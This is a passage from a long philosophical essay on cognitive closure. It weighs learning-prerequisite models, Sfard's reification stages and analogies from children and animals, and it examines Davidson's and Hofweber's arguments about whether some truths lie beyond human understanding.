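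Prerequisites in such models come partly from teachers, who judge whether a student who fails one type of problem is practically certain to fail another, and partly from the answers of very large numbers of students who use ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory. These prerequisites may reflect the usual curriculum more than the mathematics. The ten-item example treats multiplying a decimal by a whole number as a prerequisite for multiplying two binomials, even though (x + 2)(x + 3) contains no decimals. This is probably because schools teach decimals earlier.

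The model predicts what students can learn next. In elementary school mathematics, students who chose an item from their outer fringe (the items they should be ready to learn) had an estimated median success rate of 93 per cent, based on almost two million attempts. However, ALEKS offers students only items in the fringe, so there is no comparison with students who tried to skip ahead.

In 2007 the University of Illinois began using ALEKS to decide which mathematics course new students were ready for, replacing a test based on a general college admissions exam. Compared with 2006, withdrawals from the standard first calculus course were 49 per cent lower in 2007 and 81 per cent lower in 2008. Withdrawals from business calculus were 57 per cent lower in 2007 and 19 per cent lower in 2008. There was no control group, and students could use the ALEKS lessons to prepare before they enrolled,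 so better placement may not explain all of the decrease.

### From delay to closure

Doignon and Falmagne require that a student in any state of knowledge can reach any larger state by learning one item at a time. Every student who has not finished the subject is therefore ready to learn something new. Prerequisites alone only delay learning, because there is a path to every item. This is an assumption of the model, not evidence that people can learn every truth. The items come from textbooks, whose problems students are known to be able to solve.

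A truth is closed to someone, in McGinn's sense, only if no sequence of learning would lead that person to it. A student who doesn't understand derivatives and has never studied limits doesn't meet this condition, but one who has mastered every prerequisite and still cannot understand the next idea, whatever the teacher tries, might. The chess child resembles the second student.

Some truths may also be out of reach in practice because learning their prerequisites would take longer than a working life. According to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026), Lean's main mathematical library contained 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems in July 2026. Someone who learned one definition an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 67 years to learn the definitions alone. Many of them are technical conveniences that no mathematician would bother to learn, and no single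 theorem depends on them all. Understanding one truth requires only its own prerequisites, which are far fewer than the contents of the whole library.

The economist Benjamin Jones has looked for signs that these paths are getting longer. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly. He used records of 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and found the ages of about 56,000 inventors through a public birthday website. He reports three trends:

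- The average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, among people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35.
- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next, which Jones interprets as a 6 per cent increase in specialisation per decade.

The average age at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors did their great work also rose over the twentieth century, by five or six years, or about eight after controlling for field and nationality. These figures come from *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of another of his papers.

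Longer training is only one possible cause of such trends. Clancy's *age and the impact of innovations* notes that young scientists fell from 18 per cent of lead researchers on the US National Institutes of Health's main grants in 1983 to about 3 per cent in 2010. But Nintil's *age and science* raises the possibility that funders are biased against young scientists, and cites an estimate that the ageing of the workforce as a whole explains 13 per cent of the rise in scientists' average age.

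In Jones's own comparison of fields, inventors in fields with deeper knowledge surprisingly started hardly any later than others. He measured how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In 31 of 36 fields, the average age at first invention was about 29. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones suggests that people choose careers partly by weighing the training required against the rewards, so they train for about as long whatever the field, and in a deep field they learn a smaller part of it. If he is right, few people ever attempt a path that would take fifty years. Perhaps no single person then understands a truth that requires several specialties, even though someone could understand each part.

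### Why definitions are not enough

Teachers find that understanding mathematics takes more than unfolding definitions, so even a patient reader with a good reference book could not learn all of it alone. Sfard (2022), in *The long way from mathematics to mathematics education*, remembers students who could recite the definition of complex numbers but complained that they understood nothing. The professor she was assisting, a logician, suggested showing them that the definition was free of contradictions. Sfard doubted that this would help, and compared it to teaching someone to juggle with verbal instructions.

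Sfard (1991) argued in *On the Dual Nature of Mathematical Conceptions* that people usually meet a mathematical concept first as a process and only later come to see it as an object. She described three stages. In *interiorization*, the learner becomes skilled at a process, such as subtraction. In *condensation*, the learner can treat the whole process as a unit and combine it with others. In *reification*, the learner comes to see the process as an object. For example, a learner who at first sees "2 − 5" as an instruction they cannot carry out eventually sees it as the number −3, which they can add, multiply and compare with other numbers.

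Sfard illustrates the difference with an exercise that uses the whole numbers from 1 to 25 and four operations: add 5, subtract 5, add 1 and subtract 1. The solver must get from 11 to 3 without leaving the range, adding 1 to a multiple of 5, or subtracting 1 from a number that is one more than a multiple of 5. Most people have to think about it. Sfard then presents the same numbers in a square grid with five in each row, where the operations are steps south, north, east and west. The answer, two steps north and two steps east, is now easy to see. The grid adds no information, but it lets the reader take in the whole system at once. Sfard reports that the change was clear whenever she tried this in a classroom, though she gives no figures.

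Sfard also argues that people have no reason to treat a process as an object until they do something further with it, such as multiplying negative numbers. But multiplying negative numbers makes little sense to someone who doesn't yet think of them as numbers. Sfard calls this a "vicious circle", since each ability is a prerequisite for the other. In Doignon and Falmagne's model, nobody could learn two such items one at a time. Yet students do learn negative numbers, so mastery must come in degrees that the model leaves out. Sfard thinks learners have to practise for a while without fully understanding, much as children in Carey's account of bootstrapping recite number words before they know what the words mean.

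This can take years. Paul Halmos, who became a well-known mathematician, recalled working hard on lambda-matrices as a student and only beginning to understand them four or five years later. Sfard (1995), in *Reification as the birth of metaphor*, writes that she passed her graduate exams without difficulty but often lacked a sense of true understanding. She also suggests in the 1991 paper that some reifications may be practically out of reach for some students, which would come close to an item that lies on no path for them. But she also describes students who give up because the period of confusion discourages them, and her account doesn't show whether they could have succeeded. She calls the three-stage scheme "highly speculative".

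Mathematicians also have trouble understanding one another's work. Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* lists several ways to think about the derivative, including as a slope, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what one sees under an ever more powerful microscope. He remembers learning each one as something new and having to reconcile it with the others. Most of the differences between them disappear when they are written as formal definitions. Item 37 on the list describes the same derivative in terms of a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", which a student who is comfortable with slopes will find unintelligible.

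In Thurston's experience, one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes. A group in the same subfield needs an hour's talk, and the written paper takes hours or days to read. Mathematicians from other subfields may be lost within five minutes. Specialists rely on gestures, pictures and shared ways of thinking, so a few formulas can remind them of an idea they already have, while an outsider gets only the formulas.

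Thurston wrote the essay in response to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to separate speculation more clearly from proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. Jaffe and Quinn objected in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that Thurston was describing the understanding a teacher might want to give students, and had steered away from the reliability of published proofs. Their objection is reasonable as part of the original dispute, but the teacher's kind of understanding is the relevant one for whether a truth is intelligible to someone.

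### Changing the order

Some prerequisites are optional. University courses usually teach limits before derivatives, but Newton and Leibniz worked with derivatives more than a century before mathematicians defined them through limits. They reasoned with infinitely small quantities instead. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson made such quantities rigorous, and Jerome Keisler later wrote a calculus textbook based on them. Kathleen Sullivan reported in 1976 that students who learned from Keisler's book did at least as well as students taught in the usual way.

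In the four-item course, dropping the requirement to learn limits before derivatives adds one possible state and doubles the number of learning paths from two to four. Students still need to learn functions, and they must accept infinitely small quantities without seeing how Robinson constructed them, so this route only postpones some of the work.

Practice can also come later than teachers used to think. In a 1988 study, Kathleen Heid had 39 college students spend the first twelve weeks of a calculus course on concepts, while computers did the routine calculations. The students practised the calculations themselves only in the last three weeks. On a final exam of routine skills, they did almost as well as 100 students who had practised for all fifteen weeks, and they understood the concepts better. The study was small and tested whether skills must come before concepts, not whether students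 can learn one concept without knowing another.

Skipping the process stage seems harder. Textbooks often introduce a new concept as a finished object, for example by defining complex numbers as pairs of real numbers with certain properties. Sfard cites studies of algebra and functions in which students given such a definition still interpreted it as a process at first. She allows that professional mathematicians may be able to start with the object, which makes sense because they have already been through the stages with many similar concepts.

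### Inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, made a related point about ordinary argument in his 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. *Inferential distance* is the number of steps from what a listener already knows or accepts to what a speaker wants to convey. One of his examples is a biologist who defends evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation. The physicist knows from the history of physics why simplicity matters so much, but a listener without that background has been given no reason to care about it. The biologist would first have to explain what makes an explanation good, and perhaps something else before that.

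Learning a definition requires understanding the earlier definitions, but following an argument also requires accepting the earlier steps, and a listener can understand a premise yet reject it. Missing steps are also harder to notice in ordinary argument than in mathematics. Someone who doesn't know what Huber rings are can tell at once that they lack a concept, but someone who hears "simplest explanation" may not, because the words are familiar. The listener may then think the speaker is talking nonsense, and the speaker may think the listener is being stubborn.

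Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate these distances because their ancestors lived in small bands, where people knew mostly the same things and explaining something rarely took more than a step or two. He offers no test of this explanation, but people make the mistake whether or not it is right. The colloquium speakers Thurston describes make it even when everyone in the audience is a mathematician.

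## The argument by analogy from children and animals

A listener who has missed a step in an argument can usually go back for it. Philosophers who think that some truths are closed to human beings have in mind a case where going back would not help, and they often argue for it by comparing adult humans with less capable minds. The argument has two premises:

1. Some minds cannot grasp truths that adult humans can grasp.
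2. Nothing marks human minds as the top of the scale, able to grasp whatever any mind could.

The conclusion is that there are probably truths that adult humans cannot grasp either.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise. The second is harder to assess, because it matters why the lesser minds fail. An argument from analogy works only if the two cases are alike in a way that is relevant to the conclusion. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, gives the example of someone who infers that a book is worth reading because its cover is a similar colour to another good book's. McGinn relies on the fact that monkey and human minds are both biological products, and that such products come in different shapes and sizes, suited to different tasks. That likeness sounds more relevant than the colour of a cover, but it isn't relevant enough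 if monkeys fail for a reason that doesn't apply to humans.

### The lesser minds

William James used a version of the argument in 1895, and Frank Jackson used another in 1982. The best-known recent version is in Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). As Edward reports it, Nagel compares himself with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot conceive some things that he can. He then imagines beings as far above him as he is above those people. Such beings might be able to conceive things he never could.

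McGinn first says that a monkey may be able to understand things a rat cannot, and that we may be able to understand things a monkey cannot. He then suggests that when we try to understand how the brain produces consciousness, we could be like five-year-old children trying to understand relativity theory.

Hofweber gives the example of a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Aliens or gods might see our limits as we see the bee's, and they could give examples of facts that we can't represent. Hofweber says it doesn't matter whether such beings exist, because the facts would be there anyway.

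He is right that facts don't need anyone to think them, but imagining the aliens is not evidence that any facts are beyond us. We can also easily imagine a brilliant mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though there isn't one. If humans can represent everything, no alien, however clever, could truthfully say that a fact is beyond us. The evidence has to come from the lesser minds, and these differ in important ways.

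| Lesser mind | Does it exist? | Is its limit permanent? | Does it have language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGinn's five-year-olds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nagel's people with a mental age of nine | Imagined | Yes, by stipulation | Yes |
| McGinn's monkeys | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Hofweber's honeybee | Yes | Yes | No |

The argument is meant to show that adult humans, who exist and have language, have permanent limits. A really close comparison would therefore be with a mind that exists, has language and can never grasp some truth that we grasp, and none of the four is like that.

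### Children who grow up

Ordinary children are the least useful comparison. A five-year-old who can't understand relativity may understand it well enough to teach it at thirty. The children who handed over a random handful of toys when asked for three were using "three" correctly within a year or so. Such cases are evidence that understanding takes preparation, and anyone who used them as evidence of closure would have to explain why adults can't also be prepared to understand what they now can't.

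McGinn also says it would be silly to claim that Cro-Magnons could know everything. But Cro-Magnons were early modern humans, and a Cro-Magnon baby raised in a modern city could probably learn physics as well as anyone else. If so, people with minds like ours went without physics for tens of thousands of years for reasons other than cognitive closure.

Nagel avoids this problem by making the mental age permanent. People who never get past nine will never grow into the truths they miss.

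But the word "permanent" doesn't explain what these people lack. Psychologists introduced mental age to report test results. Someone has a mental age of nine if they do about as well on the test as an average nine-year-old, and two people can get the same score for different reasons. The nearest real cases are adults with intellectual disabilities. Many of them keep learning for decades, and a single age summarizes their abilities poorly.

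A reader of the website AskPhilosophers (2013) raised the same difficulty. Nagel had reportedly said that some truths are beyond people in the way that Maxwell's equations are beyond nine-year-olds. The reader thought nine-year-olds are very smart and merely lack time and information, and asked what would happen if someone had a nine-year-old's brain forever and kept adding information to it.

Maxwell's equations describe electricity and magnetism, and one of the four, ∇·B = 0, implies that magnetic field lines never begin or end at a point. Most nine-year-olds could follow this with a bar magnet and some drawings. To calculate with the equation, they would need to understand derivatives, which usually means learning functions and limits first. Suppose a sixty-year-old with a permanent mental age of nine has had lessons every week. This person might still be unable to use the equation, for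 three reasons.

The first is time. Perhaps each prerequisite takes such a person ten years, and there are so many that the person makes progress toward understanding the equation but dies before getting there. The corresponding truths for ordinary adults would be those that take more than one working life to learn.

Another possibility is that the person understands each line of a calculation but forgets the first by the time they reach the fifth. Writing the lines down would help, and so would treating several familiar steps as one. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn notes that sentences easily become too long or involved for us to understand, and he counts this as a form of closure. Hofweber would count truths of this sort as merely *de facto* ineffable.

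Finally, the person may be unable to form the concept of a derivative, however many lessons and however much paper they get. Only then would their situation be like the one McGinn thinks humans are in. But even a permanent failure to understand the equation wouldn't prove that a concept was missing, since Edward's chess child had all the concepts and still couldn't follow the explanation.

Nagel's example supports closure only if the obstacle is more than time or memory. He stipulates that the people in it will never understand, rather than reporting on anyone who has been through the lessons. The example shows what human closure would be like, but it isn't evidence that any language-using mind is closed to anything.

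The philosopher Stephen Maitzen replied to the reader on AskPhilosophers that brains have a finite capacity for storing information and calculating, and asked why their capacity for understanding would not be finite too. It surely is finite in the sense that we can't understand everything, but it doesn't follow that there is any particular truth we can't understand. Similarly, a shelf with room for a hundred books can't hold a whole library, but it can hold any one of the books unless that book is wider than the shelf. Maitzen's own example is closer to a book that is too wide, since he points out that nobody can grasp the exact mass of his car without rounding. But this is a limit on how much detail we can take in, and is little evidence that we are missing any concepts.

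### Animals and their questions

The animal version of the argument avoids the child version's problem, because a honeybee will never grow up to understand the news from Greece. But a bee differs from us in many other ways. Hofweber considers that it might have no concepts at all, and suggests that its states may carry information about the world without being thoughts that could be true or false. He replies that we can still name information that the bee can't carry, and that aliens might be able to do the same with us. This reply preserves the comparison, but it also makes the bee less like a human who has concepts and lacks a few.

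The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that animals can't even understand the questions. A monkey has never wondered what an electron is, whereas humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness. If monkeys can't understand electrons because they can't ask about them, that gives us no reason to expect that we can't understand things we *can* ask about.

Each of them adds a stronger claim, and Demircioğlu quotes both. Kriegel claims that understanding a question is "necessarily coupled with understanding its possible answers". This is plausible for a question such as "Is the door open?", since nobody understands it without knowing what "yes" and "no" would mean. It is much less plausible for "why" questions. A four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue without being able to follow an explanation of how air scatters light. So ordinary children do show that someone can understand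 a question without yet understanding its answer. Kriegel could reply that the child will be able to understand the answer later, and that he means what people can understand in principle.

Dennett appeals to the Library of Babel, a library in a Jorge Luis Borges story that contains every possible book of a certain length. He argues that one of its volumes must be the best possible account of free will in fewer than five hundred pages of short English sentences. He suggests that if we can understand every short English sentence, we could read that book.

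Dennett's argument has two weak points. First, there must be a best account in English, but it may not be any good. If the solution needs a form of thought that English cannot express, the library doesn't contain it. Second, understanding every sentence of a book doesn't guarantee understanding the book. The child in Edward's chess example understands every sentence of the explanation but cannot understand how they add up to a forced mate.

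McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, describes a race of intelligent beings who would be a counterexample to Kriegel's claim if they existed. These beings can't help thinking of objects as continuous. They understand gaps between objects but can't conceive of gaps inside them. They notice that objects can be cut and squashed, and they ask how this is possible. McGinn supposes for the sake of the example that the only answer is that objects consist of small parts with gaps between them. The beings can ask the question but never grasp the answer, and they come to regard division as a deep philosophical mystery.

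It is a good story, but the beings are harder to imagine than they first seem. They have the concepts of a gap, an object, a part and being inside something. If thinkers can freely recombine their concepts, as Shea holds, these beings should be able to think of a gap between the parts of an object. McGinn says that a quirk of their conceptual system prevents this, but the quirk would have to stop them from combining concepts they already have, which is stranger than lacking a concept. Perhaps real minds have quirks like this, but the story can't show that they do.

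### Demircioğlu's reply

Demircioğlu defends the analogy by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. An animal's closure to a property is *linguistic* if grasping the property would require understanding questions about it, which the animal can't do without language. The closure is *non-linguistic* if it doesn't depend on whether the animal understands any questions.

Some closure is probably linguistic. Demircioğlu mentions Robert Stainton's suggestion that a person might fail to grasp what a dollar or a particle accelerator is because their language has no word for it. Dennett described a cartoon in which one hippopotamus tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. No real hippopotamus could think this, and lack of language seems to be a large part of the reason, since Tuesdays exist only because people named the days.

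But language can't explain every difference between animals. Dennett himself writes that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things a dog can't. Neither animal has a human language, so the dog's failure must have some other cause, such as a poorer memory or grasp of how objects work. The objection that humans can ask questions doesn't apply to an analogy based on failures like the dog's, because the ability to ask questions doesn't explain the difference between the dog and the chimpanzee.

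Demircioğlu grants, for the sake of argument, that humans can understand questions about any property. He thinks this takes very little, since someone who asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?" has asked a question about space–time even if they know no physics. But if it takes so little, being able to ask a question is no sign that we could understand the answer. We could ask what the aliens mean by "wallereanesfsa", a predicate Hofweber invented, and be no closer to understanding it.

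The reply succeeds against the objection as Dennett and Kriegel stated it. It doesn't restore the full strength of the analogy, because language may let people not only ask questions but also learn from others and build new concepts, as children seem to do when they learn to count. Dogs lack these means of overcoming whatever holds them back. A defender of the analogy needs a kind of failure that isn't caused by a lack of language and that language can't cure. The comparison between dogs and chimpanzees meets only the first condition. Kriegel accepts that there can be problems whose solution evades us, and that nobody can presume an evolved mind to be free of every principled form of ignorance.

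### Asking a defective question

Another reply is that humans may not be asking the right questions either. In a later essay, *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn separates two ways of being unable to ask a question. In extreme interrogative closure, a mind can't ask the question in any form. In moderate interrogative closure, it can ask only a confused version, which may rest on a false assumption. One of his examples is a child who asks, "Why doesn't Tuesday follow Sunday?"

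McGinn thinks we are probably in the moderate position on consciousness. People ask how the mind "depends on" the brain or "emerges" from it, using words borrowed from other subjects, such as the weather and the behaviour of liquids. He says people have observed only that changes in the brain go with changes in the mind. It would be more honest to say that the mind stands in some relation R to the brain and that we don't know what R is.

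If he is right, Dennett and Kriegel can't assume that we understand a question well enough to answer it just because we can state it. The difference between us and a monkey would then be one of degree, since the monkey can't ask about electrons at all and we may only be able to ask about consciousness badly.

However, people have often repaired bad questions. Eighteenth-century chemists asked what substance burning materials give off, and they called it phlogiston. The question rested on a false assumption, because burning materials combine with oxygen from the air. Within a few decades, chemists found a better question by weighing things and arguing, without any increase in their mental capacity. McGinn says that our question about consciousness may never improve, and he takes our lack of progress as a sign of this. But chemists were stuck for a while too, and we can't currently tell a question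 that people will never put properly from one that they haven't put properly yet.

### A scale or a threshold

Hofweber and McGinn both place minds on a scale, and the argument's second premise depends heavily on this picture. In a blog post for Oxford University Press, *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, Hofweber puts squirrels only partway up the scale and argues that humans would be lucky to be at the top, so we shouldn't count on it. A creature with a brain the size of a truck might represent much more than we do, unless our brains happen to be just big enough to represent everything.

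Brain size is a bad guide to what a mind can understand, since elephants have much larger brains than humans but have not developed physics. There may not be a single scale of intelligence, either. McGinn compares the mind to a Swiss army knife with different tools for different jobs, and he allows that two kinds of creature could each find easy what the other finds impossible. This helps the argument a little, because if minds differ in many ways, humans could be better than every other animal at most kinds of thinking and still lack an ability that another mind has.

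A more serious problem for the luck argument is that abilities don't always increase by small steps. Someone who memorises number words one by one can name ten numbers after learning ten words, and there is always a next number they can't name. But if they learn ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, the rule guarantees, without any luck, that they can write any whole number, given enough paper.

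Human thought may have crossed a similar threshold, perhaps when people became able to combine concepts freely or to use language. The most ambitious version of this idea, the universality claim, is that any mind that can understand some explanations of a general kind can understand all of them, given time and memory. Boudry and Vlerick reach a related conclusion by arguing that scientists can combine their mental abilities in open-ended ways. They see no good reason to suspect that human comprehension has a limit.

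If there is such a threshold, Hofweber's point about luck is much weaker. Only a creature with something like language can wonder whether it is at the top of the scale, and any creature with language would already be past the threshold. Squirrels are therefore not a fair sample of the creatures that wonder about this.

Crossing a threshold need not make every thought available, though. The rule for combining digits lets us write every whole number, but writing one half requires a new sign. Humans might likewise be able to think every thought of one general kind and none of another. Evidence of a gap between humans and other animals would show that one threshold exists, but it wouldn't rule out another above us.

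Several kinds of evidence would bear on whether the scale is continuous:

- Researchers could teach an animal number words one at a time and see whether it ever realises that each new word means one more, as many children seem to do at around four. If it did, the gap between animals and humans would look smaller.
- They could look for adults who have mastered every prerequisite of some idea and still can't learn it after years of varied teaching. If better notation then helped, the obstacle was probably memory. If nothing helped, while other people learned the idea easily, that would be something like the real version of Nagel's example.
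- A long history of failure on one subject would count for something, but not much. McGinn himself calls the long failure to explain consciousness suggestive and hardly conclusive.

The second kind of evidence would matter most because it concerns minds that have language, but it would be about differences between people. Only something like Hofweber's incommunicability test could directly reveal limits that all humans share.

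### Possibility, probability or example

Supporters of the analogy disagree about how much it proves. Demircioğlu compares it to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in being lit by the Sun and having moons. On this view, the analogy is meant only to make human closure a plausible hypothesis. Reid's argument was a decent reason to look for life on other planets, but it never gave a good estimate of how likely life there was, and nobody has yet confirmed any.

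McGinn is similarly modest. After comparing us to five-year-olds, he says that this is "just a possibility claim", and he gives separate reasons for thinking that we cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness. Hofweber goes further and says that we should *expect* some facts to be beyond us.

The modest version of the argument seems right. The analogy shows that closure isn't strange, since it happens to other animals, and that an ordinary truth can be closed to some kinds of mind. Anyone who thinks humans can grasp everything also has to explain what frees them from the limits of their relatives. Language is a reasonable candidate, so the analogy alone doesn't make human closure probable. Someone who thinks language adds only a little to what a chimpanzee can do should consider human closure quite likely, while someone who thinks it makes thought open-ended should give the analogy much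 less weight.

The analogy gives no example of a truth that human minds can't grasp, or any indication of where to look for one. It would apply equally well to consciousness, free will or any other subject that people find hard. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn extends his view to the self, meaning, free will and knowledge, and asks readers only to treat the hypothesis with respect.

Some philosophers don't accept that there could be truths beyond human understanding. Nagel was arguing against people such as Donald Davidson, who denied that we can make sense of a truth that nobody could translate into our language. If the idea of a truth that no human could think makes no sense, comparisons with children and animals can't make such truths likely. Edward points out that the comparison with children explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, but doesn't address philosophers'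 reasons for rejecting that belief. He likens this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

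## Whether a truth no human could think is a coherent idea

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) set out to refute relativists, not people who believe in human limits. The relativists claim that different people organise their experience with different systems of concepts, or *conceptual schemes*, so that what is real in one scheme may not be real in another. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought the Hopi language contained a metaphysics so foreign that nobody could match it up with English, but Davidson points out that Whorf used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists before and after a revolution live in different worlds, but he described the earlier world in modern terms.

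Davidson's reasoning also bears on truths no human could think. An alien who could think them would probably have concepts we could never match with our own, and Davidson doubts that we can make sense of the idea of such concepts.

### Languages that nobody could translate

Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two people therefore have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. The failure is total if no significant range of sentences has a translation, and partial if only some do.

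Any evidence that we can't translate a creature's noises is also evidence that the noises aren't speech. This is a quick argument against the possibility of total failure of translation. Davidson accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs more support, since otherwise he would just be defining a language as something we can translate.

Davidson questions whether a chain of translations could support the idea of an untranslatable language. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too different from English for us to translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

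So the believer needs some other way to recognise a language. Philosophers had suggested that a language organises the world, or our experience of it. Davidson replies that you can organise a closet only by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by picking out things in it, and a language that picks out familiar things will be a lot like ours.

Philosophers had also suggested that a language, or the theory its speakers accept, *fits* the world or experience. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. A different scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable". Whether this makes sense depends on whether we understand truth apart from translation, and Davidson thinks we don't. He relies on a test for theories of truth by the logician Alfred Tarski, called Convention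 T. A theory of truth for a language must imply a statement like these for every sentence in it:

- "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
- "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second statement ends with an English translation of the German sentence. Nobody could complete a statement of this kind for a language that can't be translated into ours, so Davidson sees little hope of explaining what it would mean for its sentences to be true.

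This last step is doubtful. Convention T is a test for theories that we state in our own language. If we couldn't state a theory of truth for Plutonian, the reason might be that English is too limited, and Plutonians might have a good theory in Plutonian. Davidson could reply that we have no idea what "good theory" means here. But that reply assumes that we can't use "true" in a general way about sentences we don't understand, which his opponents deny.

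Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, makes a different criticism, arguing that Davidson refutes only a notion of schemes that comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this notion, a scheme is a language whose speakers hold most of its sentences true. Wang would rather give up the notion, and the translation test with it, than defend it against Davidson. Quine himself claimed less about alien schemes than Davidson's argument might suggest. He replied to Davidson that by a very alien scheme he meant only a language "awkward or baffling to translate".

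### When only some sentences have no translation

Believing in human limits doesn't require believing that translation could fail completely. The alien in Hofweber's incommunicability test speaks our language well and has trouble conveying only certain truths. Davidson is more lenient about this kind of partial failure than about total failure. He says one language may have predicates that correspond to nothing in another, and that we can understand such gaps as long as most of the translation works.

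However, Davidson denies that we could ever be forced to explain a gap by a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. His example involves two kinds of sailing boat, ketches and yawls, which differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To find out what people mean, you need to know what they believe, but you mostly find out what they believe from what they say. His solution is the *principle of charity*, which is to start by assuming that speakers are right about most things.

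According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Davidson thinks an interpreter works out what a speaker means partly by identifying something in their surroundings that both are responding to. Anyone we can interpret will therefore agree with us about a great deal. Wang and other critics reject the principle of charity, but even if it is right, it doesn't require agreement about everything. An alien might agree with us about boats, weather and arithmetic and also have a few concepts that we can't acquire.

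Children who understand only "one" and "two" can agree with an adult about two dogs, but they can't yet grasp the exact meaning of the adult's "six". They will probably learn it, but Davidson's argument about charity doesn't show that every gap between two speakers must close this way.

Davidson also doesn't claim that everyone shares a single scheme. He writes that if we can't intelligibly say that schemes differ, we can't intelligibly say that they are one either.

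### Nagel's charge of idealism

Nagel considered Davidson's view a form of idealism because it made the extent of reality depend on human minds. He opposed the idea that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. In a passage Edward quotes, Nagel writes that this idea "at first sight seems crazily self-important", since we are such small and contingent pieces of the universe.

Nagel thought his opponents wrongly assumed that general ideas, such as existence and truth, apply only to the kinds of things we have more specific ideas of. The thought "There is something for which I could never have a concept" uses only familiar ideas and seems to make sense, though it gives almost no information about the thing. Nagel used his imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine to make the same point, since they could correctly believe that some truths are beyond them.

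Edward complains that Nagel ignores his opponents' reasons for a surprisingly strong premise. They need to assume that if even one of our general concepts applies to a thing, then concepts within our grasp can represent all its properties. Nobody would accept this without an argument. Davidson offers one, based on Tarski, but Nagel quotes Davidson's conclusion without discussing his argument. The complaint is fair, but Nagel's point about general ideas suggests a reply. Perhaps "true" is itself a general idea that we can apply to sentences we could never translate.

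Edward's other objection is that Davidson's claim is about translation, and a translation may be impossible to understand. His later note, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, separates two theses:

- **The conceivability thesis:** Necessarily, if something exists, it is possible for someone who counts as one of us to conceive that it exists.
- **Davidson's thesis:** Necessarily, every true sentence in another language has a translation into our language.

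Someone can accept the second thesis and reject the first. A superior being might write out a truth in ordinary English, and we might still be as lost as the child who can't follow the checkmate. Davidson can therefore accept that some truths are beyond human understanding, so Nagel hasn't shown that Davidson is an idealist.

If Edward is right, Davidson's argument would rule out truths that need a concept we can't acquire, but not truths that are too intricate for us to follow. Modern mathematics fits Davidson's thesis fairly well. English had no term for perfectoid spaces in 1900, but someone could have explained the term step by step using words that English already had. However, humans can learn every term that mathematicians have introduced, so this example doesn't show whether there are terms we can't learn.

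### More facts than sentences

Hofweber gives an argument for ineffable facts that relies only on counting. A language has finitely many basic words, and every sentence has a finite length. You could therefore list all possible sentences, beginning with the one-word sentences, then the two-word sentences, and so on. Every sentence would have a numbered place in the list, so the sentences are *countable*, even though there are infinitely many of them.

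The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, aren't countable. Given any numbered list of infinite decimals, you can construct one that isn't on it by making its first digit differ from the first digit of the first number, its second digit differ from the second digit of the second number, and so on. (Using no 0s or 9s avoids a complication with numbers that have two decimal forms, such as 1, which equals 0.999….) For each real number *r*, it is a fact that *r* is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences.

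Hofweber considers the reply that one sentence can state different facts on different occasions, as "I'll have another one of those" does. He doubts that this helps much with real numbers, because it is unclear how anyone would point at one. He also gives a more general version of the argument. However many facts we can state, we can consider a set with more members. For each member, there is the fact that it belongs to the set, so there must be more of these facts than we can state, and most of them must be facts we cannot state.

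But Hofweber also says that we may borrow names for objects, and this defeats the argument. Suppose that no description in English picks out a certain real number, and an alien who can refer to it tells us that its name is "Zed". We already have the concept of a real number, so once we have the name, we can say that Zed is a real number and infer that its square isn't negative. The alien could also read us as many of Zed's digits as we had time to hear.

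Hofweber agrees that such arguments fail if we take access to objects for granted. The counting argument proves that there are more facts than English sentences, but we already knew from the example of the grains of sand that humans can't state every fact in practice. It doesn't show that any fact requires a concept or a form of thought that we could never have.

### Why should thought and reality match?

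Hofweber also argues that if humans could represent every fact, this would need an explanation. The range of facts is distinct from the range of human thought, so it would be surprising if the two matched exactly. The world's influence on our minds can explain why our thoughts are often accurate, but not why we could represent every fact.

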